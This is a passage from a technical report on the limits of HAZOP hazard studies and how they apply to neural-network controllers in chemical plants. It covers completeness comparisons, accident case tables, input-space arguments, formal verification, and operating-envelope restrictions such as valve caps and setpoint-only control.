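The consultancy says the biggest gap is in the analysis of startup, shutdown and other non-routine operations. It estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen during these operations, and that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited don't examine them properly. Suppose a team finds 95% of the major scenarios in steady running and examines nothing else. If the consultancy's accident estimate is right, the team has dealt with the scenarios behind only 19–29% of major accidents, plus any startup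 accidents that share a cause with an entry already on its list. On Taylor's two measures, its coverage of risk sources could look excellent while its coverage of expected loss was poor.

MacGregor, who runs a Canadian engineering firm, compared three real HAZOPs with a rival method called Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). Before a PFFM meeting, an analyst follows the flow through the drawing and lists the ways each component could fail or an operator could make a mistake. The team then works through these causes, adds any that are missing and decides what each could lead to. The three HAZOPs had experienced facilitators and satisfied the companies that paid for them.

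| Facility | Causes listed by HAZOP | Causes listed by PFFM | HAZOP as a share of PFFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy oil upgrade | 62 | 93 | 67% |
| Natural gas well | 72 | 119 | 61% |
| Delayed coking unit | 688 | 1,470 | 47% |

MacGregor promotes PFFM and prepared the lists for the first two facilities without a review team, so the comparison is hardly neutral. A longer list also isn't necessarily better. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks* that only about 10–30% of the scenarios the Loughborough program identified were correct and useful. At the coking unit, PFFM produced more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but only about a third more recommendations, although the plant had already carried out some of the HAZOP's recommendations.

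The particular omissions are better evidence than the totals. Two of the three HAZOPs did not consider an external fire. The teams assumed that locked valves were in the positions shown on the drawing. They also assumed that considering each valve's failure separately covered a loss of instrument air, the compressed air that drives the valves, although such a loss can move many valves at once. At the heavy oil facility, the HAZOP listed almost as many causes as PFFM in the first part of the plant (23 against 24) but far fewer in the last (2 against 10). MacGregor suspects the team was tired or short of time.

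PFFM also missed 95 causes that the coking-unit HAZOP contained, and at the heavy oil facility the HAZOP team raised five that only someone who worked there could have known. Suokas and Karvonen (1985), in *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, found a similar pattern at part of a phenol plant and at a system for feeding black liquor, a by-product of paper pulping. Their software, which traced each unwanted event back to its possible causes, missed some hazardous deviations that the HAZOPs had identified, mainly because its models of the components were incomplete. But it identified some causes more accurately than the HAZOPs did.

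The most recent measurement has a known denominator, the safeguards shown on plant drawings. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared these with the safeguards recorded in the worksheets of 16 HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities. Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method, and it tended to improve when companies repeated a study. This is again relative completeness, measured only against the drawings. A worksheet that mentions every alarm and relief valve on the drawing could still lack a scenario for which the plant has no safeguard.

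### The fertilizer plant

A 2022 comparison of HAZOP with STPA at a fertilizer plant, by Kamran Jamal and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of controllers. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) calls it the most scientific and useful comparison of the two methods. Leveson created STPA, so she is not a neutral judge.

The system removed carbon dioxide from process gas under both automatic and human control. Before startup, a qualified team led by facilitators with decades of experience carried out a HAZOP, and others independently reviewed the results. The study generated 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions and procedures.

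The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributor was the lack of a requirement for a valve supplying seal gas to shut when the methanator tripped. A methanator is a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, and seal gas keeps process gas from leaking out around moving parts. None of the 436 actions covered the requirement.

A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information available before startup and knowing nothing of the fire. It drew the plant as a set of human and automatic controllers, with the commands each could issue and the feedback each received, and looked for circumstances in which a command would be unsafe. Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections the plant later made. It also found missing or unsafe logic in the automatic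 controls, and situations in which controllers could work against each other, such as an automatic trip coinciding with an operator's command to open a valve. Leveson reports that the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

The result is striking, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The plant had already had an accident that its HAZOP missed, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that accident. A fair comparison would include plants where a HAZOP action prevented a fire that STPA would have overlooked, but nobody hears about fires that were prevented. Leveson herself says that very few scientific comparisons exist and that the process industry needs more. The case does show that a large, expert and carefully reviewed HAZOP can miss a fault in automatic logic, even logic as simple as "if this trips, shut that valve".

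### Failures of practice

Companies could prevent some omissions by running HAZOPs better, but not all. The distinction matters for learned controllers because a company can fix poor practice before installing one.

R. M. Qadir (2014) built a fault tree for the HAZOP process itself, working backward from a flawed study to everything that could produce one. Wu and Lind (2017), in *Combining empirical knowledge and first principles qualitative and quantitative models in HAZOP*, reproduce the 17 sources of trouble it identified, 12 of them with examples from American accidents. Most of the examples come from Chemical Safety Board investigations:

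| Accident | What the hazard analysis lacked |
|---|---|
| BP Amoco Polymers, Georgia, 2001 | Safe operating limits; startup and shutdown |
| Formosa Plastics, Illinois, 2004 | Key guide words for batch processes; lessons from earlier incidents |
| Sterigenics, California, 2004 | Explosion scenarios for explosive concentrations of gas |
| BP Texas City refinery, 2005 | Startup and shutdown; human error; the fact that two alarms did not work |
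| T2 Laboratories, Florida, 2007 | An understanding of the hazards of the reaction |
| Chevron Richmond refinery, California, 2012 | The type of corrosion that caused the failure |

Nearly all of these are failures of practice. A team could have applied the guide words for batch processes, considered startup or checked that the alarms worked. In another case, involving an accidental release of oleum (a concentrated form of sulphuric acid) in Pennsylvania, the team's drawing left out the emergency power supply.

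Whitty and Foord (2009), in *Is HAZOP Worth All the Effort It Takes?*, describe similar problems in the HAZOPs they led. Some companies skipped the design review that should come first, and the team then spent its time on trivial actions. Others never settled whether the study covered utilities, which would include a loss of instrument air. Some companies had given up HAZOP or cut it back, while others treated it as a formality because their procedures required it.

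One of the 17 sources is an inherent limitation of the method, and it has no accident listed beside it. An investigator can point to a guide word that a team left out but would struggle to prove that no guide word could have helped, so the lack of an accident does not mean that the method has no limits.

### Limits of the method

*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives ten reasons why a study may miss an accident. Baybutt, of Primatech, wrote partly with lawsuits in mind, and he argues that it is unfair to blame a team for an omission without evidence that it did its job badly. Some of his reasons would affect even the best team, but several concern practice, such as a team being satisfied with finding one serious hazard and moving on before it has finished with that part of the plant.

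A HAZOP team can apply only what its members know, and they are usually people who know that plant well rather than experts in every way that steel can fail or chemicals can react. They also cannot list a failure mechanism that nobody has discovered yet. Experience can even mislead, according to Baybutt, because operators get used to temperatures above the normal range if nothing bad follows, until one leads to a runaway reaction. On the reactor in this report's example, a crew that had often seen 100 °C might accept an entry that ends at 130 °C without much scrutiny.

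Sequences of several events are harder still. The coking-unit HAZOP listed 688 causes, some of them duplicates. These form 236,328 pairs, which would take the team about 3,900 hours to review at one minute each, whereas the study took 12 days. Teams therefore mostly consider causes one at a time and add a combination when someone thinks of it. They also tend to judge combinations too unlikely to be credible. Baybutt points out that designers arrange plants so that a major fire or explosion requires several failures, which makes HAZOP weakest on the most harmful accidents.

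Another of his reasons is that a team may not fully understand a complicated control system, and may not realise this or may be reluctant to admit it. Cameron and colleagues add the breadth and depth of the outcomes a team has to consider and the repetitiveness of the work. These are limits of both practice and method, because a better leader can keep a team alert for longer, but not indefinitely.

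A good HAZOP list can go out of date. Wu and Lind describe a hazard evaluation as a snapshot, because even a small later change in design, operation or maintenance may affect safety. Pasman and Rogers note a tendency to require a new HAZOP every five years for this reason, and recommend learning from near misses in between.

### The same gaps with a network in the loop

A plant that replaces a PID loop with a neural network therefore starts from a deviation list that is already incomplete. Mistakes in how teams carry out a HAZOP would be much the same for both controllers. For example, a team that ignores startup will do so with either controller, and the remedy in both cases is to study startup.

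The method's limits matter more for the network. A team can often dismiss "more feed" together with "less coolant" because two separate faults would have to coincide. One bad response from the network could produce both, so the team can't dismiss the pair for that reason. Loss of instrument air also moves several valves at once, but engineers decide beforehand which way each valve will go when the air fails, so the team can write a single entry and work out its consequences.

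Retraining is also a problem because it can change how the network responds to any set of readings without altering a pipe or valve on the drawing. A company that repeats its HAZOP only when the drawing changes would miss this. Misdiagnosis of the process state was among the hardest contributors to identify with the Finnish methods, and a network that closes the coolant valve when its readings are accurate makes a very similar mistake. An engineer could have read the faulty automatic logic at the fertilizer plant line by line, but can't read a network's weights that way.

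All of this widens existing gaps, but it does not yet show that a network creates a different kind of gap, one that more time, better practice or borrowed techniques could not narrow. The usual argument that it does starts from the number of inputs, because 200 readings can combine in more ways than any team could examine.

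## The argument from high-dimensional behaviour

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A HAZOP needs failure modes that the team can list.
2. A neural controller has no short list of failure modes, because any region of its input space (the set of all readings it could receive) may hold an error of its own.
3. An error in one region reveals little about the other regions.
4. So no deviation list for a plant with a neural controller is complete.

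*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, contains perhaps the strongest published version of steps 2 to 4. Adelard calls it "essentially impossible" to work out systematically which inputs will make an AI component fail. It argues that engineers cannot interpolate safely between tests, because the output is often a badly behaved function of the inputs, and that surprising failures make it hard to trust any failure analysis as complete. Adelard was considering all kinds of AI, including systems that process images and video, so its claims may be weaker for a reactor with 200 readings and three valves.

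### What the large numbers prove

Divide each of the network's 200 inputs into just two values, high and low. That makes 2^200 cells, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that had checked a billion cells a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them. The numbers on the output side are smaller but still hopeless for a meeting. The three valves take one of 64 combinations each minute, so ten minutes allow

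$$64^{10}=2^{60}\approx 1.2\times 10^{18}$$

sequences.

Nobody can read a list of that length, but a team may not have to. Consider a controller that sets the coolant valve by a plain weighted sum of the same 200 readings:

$$u=b+\sum_{i=1}^{200}w_i x_i$$

This controller also has 2^200 cells, or about 10^60. Yet a spreadsheet is enough to find the readings that close the valve furthest, because each reading affects the output independently. They are the lowest possible value for each reading with a positive weight and the highest for each with a negative weight. These 200 simple choices cover every cell, so the number of inputs cannot be the reason a HAZOP fails.

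A neural network is harder to check because its inputs interact. A high pressure reading may open the valve or close it, depending on the other 199 readings. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in a given region makes a network produce a forbidden output. In the worst case, the known exact methods take time exponential in the size of the network. This is a better reason for pessimism than the number of cells, although many real networks are easier than the worst case.

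The physics of the plant also rules out most of the cells. A large tank takes many minutes to warm up, so its temperature cannot alternate between high and low from one sample to the next. If each of the 20 measurements crosses its midpoint at most once in ten minutes, each has 20 possible patterns instead of 1,024. The whole input then has 20^20 patterns, or about 10^26. If four such quantities determined all 20 measurements, the input would have only 160,000 patterns. These figures are guesses about an invented plant, but measurements around a real tank depend on one another in much the same way.

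A broken sensor ends that dependence. A thermometer stuck at 60 °C while its neighbours read 95 °C produces a combination of readings that never occurs in a healthy plant, and a HAZOP largely deals with such situations. Adelard expects surprising behaviour to be more likely on inputs that the training data represent poorly, such as those produced when other components fail.

The 10^18 valve sequences shrink much further. In the crude heat balance for the reactor, a complete loss of cooling warms the tank by 1 °C a minute. With feed *q* and coolant flow *f* as multiples of normal, the temperature changes at

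$$\frac{dT}{dt}=q-f\,\frac{T-20}{70}\quad\text{°C per minute}$$

Suppose the feed valve passes 1.5 times the normal feed when fully open. Then the tank can warm by at most 1.5 °C a minute, whatever the network does. Starting from 90 °C, it can reach at most 105 °C in ten minutes, so none of the 10^18 sequences reaches the trip at 110 °C.

This conclusion depends on a model that ignores the extra heat a reaction releases as it warms and assumes a full tank. If the network had earlier opened the product valve and left the tank half full, the same heat would warm half as much liquid, at up to 3 °C a minute, and the temperature would reach the trip point in less than seven minutes. An early move can also make a later one worse by letting unreacted feed build up while the tank is cold. The team therefore has to find everything the tank can store and then consider the order of moves, for which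 HAZOP has the guide words *before* and *after*. This takes hours of chemical engineering, but the resulting list is far shorter than 10^18 entries.

### Deviations and failure modes

Step 1 fits failure mode and effect analysis better than HAZOP, which lists deviations in the pipes and vessels. Leveson similarly contrasts HAZOP with fault trees, which deal only with failures.

If the company gave the network 2,000 inputs instead of 200, the number of high-low cells would rise from about 10^60 to about 10^602, but the number of valve combinations would stay at 64. That number would grow only if the company put another valve under the network's control, and a fourth valve would raise it to 256.

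A defender of the argument can reply that a HAZOP row also has a column for causes, and that the team needs the cause to judge the safeguards. But teams already write causes as broad categories. "Coolant pump fails" covers worn bearings, a tripped breaker, a broken coupling and faults nobody on the team has heard of. The entry is useful because all these faults leave the same safeguards working.

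A team can sort the network's triggers in the same way, by applying the one-judgement test. If the network closes the coolant valve while all its readings are accurate, the high-temperature alarm and the trip both still work. If it closes the valve because a thermometer that it shares with the alarm reads low, only the trip is left. Two entries are therefore enough for this valve:

- the network closes the coolant valve and the alarm can still sound;
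- the network closes the coolant valve and a bad reading has disabled the alarm.

Any of the 2^200 cells that closes the valve falls under one entry or the other, and nobody has to identify those cells. But the team still does not know how often either entry will occur, or what the feed valve will be doing at the time.

### Other controllers without a failure list

Chemical plants have run on computers for decades, and nobody has a list of all the ways their software could go wrong. Leveson thinks "failure" is the wrong word for most of what does go wrong, because software does not wear out or stop at random. It does what its developers intended, and people often recognise only in retrospect that this was unsafe in the plant. She traces most software-related losses to requirements in which the developers assumed something false about the plant or did not provide for a state it could reach.

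Her main example is the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators had replaced a reactor's catalyst during a short stop and were warming the reactor with ethylbenzene to restart it. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. The two reacted, gas formed and the pressure rose. An automatic system closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded even though all the protective devices had worked as designed.

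The plant had no learned controller, and its hazard analysts still missed the scenario. Human operators are an even clearer case, because they take in far more than 200 readings and nobody has tried to list every situation that might lead one of them to close the wrong valve. Leveson says that operators now mostly supervise automation, and that they make errors because they are confused about the state of the plant rather than through random slips. HAZOP teams deal with this by listing the few things an operator can do and leaving most of the reasons open.

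Model predictive control is an intermediate case. When the process model is linear, engineers can solve the whole control problem in advance, and the solution is a set of regions with one straight-line formula in each. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, did this for a simulated reactor based on a real accident and got seven regions. Another of their controllers had more than 2,000. They then built a neural network that reproduces such a set of formulas exactly. An engineer could read the reactor's seven formulas in an afternoon, so a neural network controller can be readable. But their method then trains the network on the full nonlinear process, which adds a nonlinear term in every region, and the seven formulas no longer describe it.

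Engineers carry out HAZOPs on plants with human operators, even though there is no failure list for operators either. Step 2 is therefore not an objection to HAZOP for neural controllers in particular, unless the lack of a list is a worse problem for networks than for operators.

Adelard gives reasons to think that learned controllers are harder to analyse and correct than conventional software. With conventional software, engineers start from a specification, trace each requirement into the code and can usually correct a fault without disturbing the rest. They can do none of this with a trained network, and even predicting the effect of a change is infeasible for all but the simplest models. These disadvantages matter less to a HAZOP team listing what the valves can do than to engineers trying to find and remove the network's faults.

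Computers can also do more than step 2 implies. Marzari and colleagues review several methods, one of them exact, that enumerate the regions of input space in which a network breaks a stated rule. On the reactor, the rule might be "never close the coolant valve while the tank is above 100 °C". The exact method would then give a complete list of the regions that break that rule, although it checks one control step at a time and can require too much computation for larger networks. The natural extension is proof over whole regions.

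### What one test reveals about its neighbours

Step 3 is not literally true of most networks. If it were, each test result would apply only to the exact readings used, and testing would be pointless. Suppose the reactor's network is smooth enough that when no reading moves by more than 1% of its instrument's range, the coolant flow changes by at most 2% of normal. Suppose also that a test at one set of readings gives a coolant flow 5% short. With normal feed, the tank would reach the trip only at a shortfall of 22%. The flow would have to fall by another 17% of normal, so at least one reading would have to move by at least 8.5% of its range. One test therefore covers a box of readings that extends 8.5% of the range on each side of every tested value.

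Engineers can get a safe value for that 2% by multiplying the sizes of the weights in successive layers, but the result is usually much too pessimistic.

Many networks also have a more exact structure. ReLU, one of the most common nonlinear functions, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so for any set of readings, each of the reactor network's 128 hidden units is either on or off. Within a region of readings where none of them switches, each valve opening, before it is limited to 0–100%, is a straight-line function of the 200 readings, and the formula at one point holds throughout the region.

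The network's output also doesn't jump where two formulas meet. If the network shuts the coolant valve completely at one set of readings, it shuts the valve at least almost completely at sufficiently similar readings, so a dangerous error cannot be confined to a single set of readings.

The number of regions could still be enormous, since 128 units allow 2^128 on-off patterns. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many a controller crosses. They trained networks of 18 different shapes, with 32 to 192 hidden units, on four tasks with simulated robots that run, walk or swim. In the task they report most fully, the number of region boundaries along the final controller's path rose by only about half during training, although they had thought that training might pack the regions tightly around the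 states the robot visits often, to allow finer control there. The number of boundaries depended mainly on the number of hidden units, and additional layers made little difference.

This is evidence against Adelard's picture of a function full of unexpected artefacts, at least near the paths a controller normally follows. But Cohan and colleagues counted regions, not errors. A controller with few regions can still be wrong in one of them, or so steep that a small change in the readings moves the valve a long way. They also used robots with working sensors, so they did not test the stuck-thermometer case.

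Smoothness has a more serious limit when there are many inputs. A box 17% wide covers about a sixth of each reading's range, so covering the whole input space of 200 readings would take 6^200 tests, more than 10^155. If a plant's readings vary in only four independent directions, 6^4 = 1,296 tests would be enough. Whether testing can cover the input space depends on which case is closer to the truth, and sensor faults push a plant toward the first.

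Rare errors also occur in systems with very few inputs. In *ShardNet* (2026), the controller follows a learned function that marks which states are safe. In one experiment, on a system with only two state variables, the researchers sampled 3,000 starting points from the area marked safe and ran the controller for ten steps from each. With an unverified function, 20 runs (0.667%) broke the safety limits. A team that tried only 100 random starting points would have had about an even chance of seeing no violation. With verified functions, no runs broke the limits, so a check that covers a whole area can catch errors that sampling misses.

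Braniff and Tian report something similar for their simulated reactor, which has to stay below 480 K (207 °C). They trained two controllers with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One stayed within the limit from all ten test starting points both before and after training, but broke it once during the 50 training runs in between. The other broke it nine times during training and then passed all ten tests. Neither is a clean example of a sharp error, because training changes the network and the algorithm deliberately adds random moves. But the results do show that passing ten tests is weak evidence that a controller will stay within the limit.

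An error can also occur some time before the harm it causes. Marzari and colleagues note that a controller may be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate, because its own moves determine which states it meets next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is already travelling too fast to brake before an obstacle. No good move is left by then, and the mistake happened many steps earlier. On the reactor, the mistake might be letting the tank drain, and a team that examined only the readings just before the trip would be looking too late in the record.

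Kresse and colleagues work with networks whose inputs take only a few fixed levels. This divides the states into finitely many cells with one action in each, so a complete list of the controller's responses exists, although with 200 inputs it could again be unmanageably long. When a safety check fails, their method searches backward for an earlier action to change, then changes it only in the affected cells. They contrast this with retraining, which alters the controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. Ordinary networks share their weights among all regions, so errors in different regions are not independent in the way step 3 supposes. The shared weights make it possible to learn about one region from another, but they also make repairs risky.

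### One cause, several valves

A better argument than the four-step one starts from the outputs. The network computes all three valve openings from the same 64 numbers in its last hidden layer, so anything that goes wrong before that layer can affect all three valves in the same minute.

This matters because HAZOP teams mostly consider single causes. Baybutt (2013), in *Treatment of multiple failures in process hazard analysis*, warns that a study which ignores combinations may also underestimate the risk of the scenarios it does find. The combinations he has in mind include failures that start a scenario together, safeguards that fail together, and background conditions that make one failure worse. The reactor shows how a dangerous pair can look harmless in separate rows:

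| Deviation | Where the tank would settle | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 26% more feed | 108 °C | No demand on the trip |
| 21% less coolant | 109 °C | No demand on the trip |
| Both together | 132 °C | Damage unless the trip works |

The combination of faults in the last row is much more likely with the network than with separate controllers. If each fault were present 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would occur together 0.01% of the time. If a single bad response by the network caused both, they would occur together 1% of the time, a hundred times as often.

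Some joint errors are harmless. If a network cut feed and coolant by the same fraction, their ratio would not change and the tank would stay at 90 °C. Training rewards such matched moves because holding the temperature steady requires them, so they may well be the more common kind of joint error. Engineers would have to measure how often the particular network makes unmatched ones.

Independence can also fail between the initial fault and the controller's response. A HAZOP scenario usually starts with one fault and assumes that the rest of the plant, including the controller, works normally. But if networks go wrong most often on unfamiliar readings, as Adelard expects, a broken sensor or a blocked strainer makes the controller more likely to misbehave just when correct control matters most. The team therefore cannot treat the fault and the network's bad response as independent and dismiss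 their coincidence as too rare.

The team can go through all 63 valve deviations, treating the network as a possible cause of each, and check that the trip protects against every one. But it has no way to dismiss any of them as too improbable to spend money on.

### Frequencies without triggers

It can be possible to estimate how often a bad response will happen without listing the readings that trigger it, so the other surviving part of the argument, which denies this, is too strong as stated. Reliability engineers assign frequencies to pump failures without listing everything that might stop a pump, because they have counted how often similar pumps stopped. Lacking such a record is a bigger obstacle to estimating frequency than lacking a list of triggers.

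Adelard reaches a similar view from a different starting point. A fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so its failures are in principle systematic, like those of any other program. But nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause failures, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random.

Treating the failures as random does not tell us how often they happen, though. One pump's history is informative about another pump of the same model, but the reactor's network is the only one of its kind, and retraining replaces it with a different one, for which the old operating record is weak evidence. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but it doesn't show how often they would occur in the plant. The 0.667% in *ShardNet* is a proportion of the starting points that the researchers chose to sample. To convert it into failures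 per year, a plant would have to know how often it starts from such points, which depends on feed quality, maintenance and the operators.

A HAZOP team can usually write a complete set of entries for a pump and fill in their likelihood during the meeting. It can also write a complete set for the network's moves, but it cannot fill in their likelihood during the meeting.

### HAZOP methods for learned systems

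In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), Qi and colleagues call it infeasible to apply HAZOP directly to a learning-enabled system, meaning a physical system with machine-learned parts. They instead propose HILLS, which divides the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the process by which people build and maintain the learned part, and the inside of the learned part. HILLS applies HAZOP at each level, with new nodes and guide words, to identify hazards, causes, security threats and ways to reduce them. It then links the findings across levels.

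On the reactor, the top level would contain "less coolant" as before. The middle level might add "the training simulator did not include startup", and the bottom level "values in a hidden layer fall outside the range seen in training". Together they form a chain in which the network never trained on startup, so its internal values are abnormal during startup, so it closes the coolant valve. The chain still does not identify the readings, but it gives the team a fixable cause.

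Qi and colleagues illustrated the method on an autonomous underwater vehicle rather than a plant. The vehicle has to interpret its surroundings, whereas the reactor's network receives 200 numbers whose meaning the engineers already know. A plant team might therefore get less from the bottom level and more from the middle one.

Later work has mostly stayed with vehicles. Molloy (2022) adapted HAZOP-style guide words to systems that perceive their surroundings by machine learning, allowing for environmental effects such as those on optical sensors, and applied them to part of a road vehicle. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) is a survey that also introduces DeepSTPA, a version of Leveson's method for systems with learned parts. It starts from the premise that engineers can normally find root causes in a traditional system from failure information alone, because they understand its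 specification and implementation well. One of its case studies is an emergency braking system controlled by reinforcement learning, which is closer to a valve controller than a camera is. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) moves further from plants, with guidelines for applying STPA to machine-learning software, where many of the harms are not physical.

The version closest to a conventional HAZOP comes from the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, though it is not HSE policy. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) keeps the usual worksheet and adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". His example is a driverless cart that carries materials around a factory. Under "misinterpretation", the cart's navigation system treats a reflective floor as open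 space, causing a collision.

The term "drift" would be useful on the reactor because, as deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, the tank responds more slowly than the simulator did, and the network's moves gradually stop fitting the plant. "Overconfidence" has no obvious application, since the network outputs valve openings and no measure of confidence.

Like the old guide words, the new ones also lead to vague entries. The worksheet's entry for drift lists consequences ranging from higher energy use to minor collisions, which would need different safeguards. "Generalisation failure", another new guide word, covers any situation the cart has not met before, much like "other than". In March 2026, Adelard still listed guide words for the typical faults of AI systems as a subject for future research.

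Chambers does assign frequencies to AI errors. He also adapts layer of protection analysis, in which a team estimates how often a scenario starts and then how much each safeguard reduces the risk. One scenario starts with a navigation error caused by drift, and the other with a person stepping unexpectedly into the cart's path. He assigns each starting event a frequency of 0.1 a year without supporting data, so the numbers look like placeholders. A detector meant to catch the AI's errors may share them if it learned from similar data, so Chambers concludes that a team cannot assume its layers of protection are independent.

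## Restricting the operating envelope and proving behaviour inside it

A company that cannot say how often its network will make a bad move can still limit how bad that move could be. It can run the network only under certain conditions, cap the size of its moves, or let it choose only setpoints or recipe values. The conditions and caps define the controller's operating envelope. All three restrictions shorten the deviation list, and a small envelope also makes it easier to prove that the network obeys a rule for every reading it could receive.

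### When the network may run

Engagement conditions are tests that the plant has to pass before the network takes control, and to keep passing while the network stays in control. Engineers can start from the range of conditions that the training simulator reproduces well, then narrow it until whatever takes over at the edge has enough time to act. On the reactor, the conditions might be these:

| Condition | What it keeps away from the network |
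|---|---|
| Tank reads 85–95 °C | A cold tank full of unreacted feed; a tank close to the trip |
| Tank 60–80% full | A half-empty tank, which warms faster |
| Coolant supply at 24 °C or below | Hot days, when the coolant removes less heat |
| Steady running for at least an hour | Start-up and the upsets that follow it |
| Every sensor passes its checks | Readings that the plant already knows to be faulty |

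The coolant supply can still reach 30 °C, but the PID loop will then be in control, so the team can fill in that row as it would for any conventional plant. The team no longer needs the rows on how the network would respond to warm coolant or a half-empty tank.

The conditions also add rows to the deviation list. The network might stay in control after a condition fails, or an operator might override a condition to keep the network running. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies in December 2025, lists bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of putting AI into industrial plants.

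### Fixed limits on its moves

Engineers can program a cap on each valve in the ordinary control system, downstream of the network, so that it holds whatever the network outputs. Suppose the caps let the feed rise to at most 110% of normal and the coolant fall to no less than 90%. In the crude heat balance for the reactor, the worst combination that the caps permit would settle at

$$T = 20+70\times\frac{1.1}{0.9}\approx 106\ \text{°C}$$

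The trip acts at 110 °C, so this combination does not trigger it, and the team does not need to know which readings would cause the combination. If the caps also stop the network from shutting any valve completely, each valve has three possible positions (less, as intended, more) instead of four, and the number of valve deviations falls from 63 to 26.

Engineers choose the caps by working backwards from the harm. The tank reaches its trip temperature when the ratio of feed to coolant exceeds 1.29, and the caps keep the ratio at or below 1.22. The margin between them has to cover everything else that varies. Each extra degree in the coolant supply adds a degree to the tank, so the caps are sufficient only while the supply stays below about 24 °C, which is why the engagement conditions use that figure.

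The caps still leave some deviations on the list. Faults elsewhere in the plant can combine with moves that the caps allow. A worn pump that delivers 15% less coolant would raise the tank to 102 °C with the valves at their normal positions, but to 121 °C if the network was also moving them as far as the caps allow. Other deviations build up over time. If a full tank holds two hours' worth of feed and the network draws off product 10% faster than feed arrives, the tank will be half empty after ten hours, even though every valve has stayed within its cap. Guarding against this requires the engagement condition on the level.

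The third kind comes from the caps. If an upstream fault halves the feed, the right response is to halve the coolant, but the cap holds the coolant at 90% and the tank cools toward 59 °C. The reaction may then stall, and unreacted feed will collect until something warms the tank. Limits that change with the plant's state avoid this, but they require a more complex check while the plant runs.

A rate limit restricts how fast a valve may move. In the heat balance, a coolant valve that closes suddenly brings the tank from 90 °C to the trip temperature in 20 minutes. If the limit lets the flow fall by only one percentage point of normal a minute, the tank takes a little over an hour to get there. On its own, a rate limit gives people time to notice the mistake but does not prevent the harm. It can also slow a correct response, so engineers might let the coolant valve open quickly but close slowly.

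This arithmetic holds only if nobody changes the caps. Where operators set the bounds while the plant runs, as they do with Imubit's product, the deviation list needs a separate row for "bound set too wide".

### Letting it choose only setpoints or recipe values

The network could instead choose a temperature setpoint between 85 and 95 °C and leave the coolant valve to the PID loop. The worksheet would then list only three deviations for the network: a setpoint that is too high, too low or badly timed. The rows for the valve would again apply to the PID loop. A setpoint of 95 °C might spoil the product, but it is still 15 °C below the trip.

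Bloor and colleagues describe several versions of this design. Some agents tune the gains of PID loops, and one research group built the PID formula into the network. In another version, the agent plans economical schedules and passes them to a model predictive controller, which keeps the plant within its constraints.

The most direct comparison with valve-level control comes from *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025), which simulated an industrial reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Plants often run such reactors from a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed at this rate until the tank holds this much". Brandner and Lucia wrote a recipe with three phases and 14 adjustable values, including the temperature setpoint and two PID gains for each phase. Their agent set those values as the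 batch went on but could not add, skip or reorder steps.

Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 agents to control the reactor directly, and tested everything on the same 50 starting conditions. Only 58 of the direct agents finished each of the 50 batches within five hours, and only two of those broke the constraints in fewer than 5% of the states they passed through. The best broke them in 1.54% of states, or about six times a batch. The recipe agents they selected broke none, and finished batches more than an hour sooner on average than a reasonable fixed recipe.

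Fifty batches without a violation are limited evidence, since a controller that broke a constraint in 6% of batches would have about a one in 20 chance of passing the test. The direct agents may also have done badly partly because the reward or training method suited them poorly. But the recipe's advantage for a HAZOP team doesn't depend on the test results. The team can take the 14 values one at a time and ask what happens if each is too high or too low, which makes 28 entries, and can discuss a recipe step in ordinary language.

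Some of the entries could cause harm. The first phase runs until the contents reach a mass that the agent chooses, so "more" could mean an overfilled tank unless the engineers cap that value. The PID gains are harder to limit safely, because a gain within a reasonable range can still make the loop oscillate in some conditions. An agent that chooses only setpoints avoids this problem, but a plant like the one at Yokkaichi, where PID and APC had already fallen short, would lose much of the benefit by putting a PID loop back between the agent and the process.

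### Proving a rule for every reading

Caps and conditions do not show how the network behaves inside the envelope. Engineers can state a rule and prove that the network satisfies it for every possible set of readings in a region by calculating with whole ranges of numbers.

Take a very small network with two inputs, each a reading scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one output, a valve opening in percent:

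$$y = 40 + 30\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + 20\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$$

The two "max" terms are the hidden units. Suppose the rule is that the valve must never open beyond 75%. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each input with its range and carries the ranges through the formula:

1. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −1 and 1, so the first "max" lies between 0 and 1 and adds between 0 and 30.
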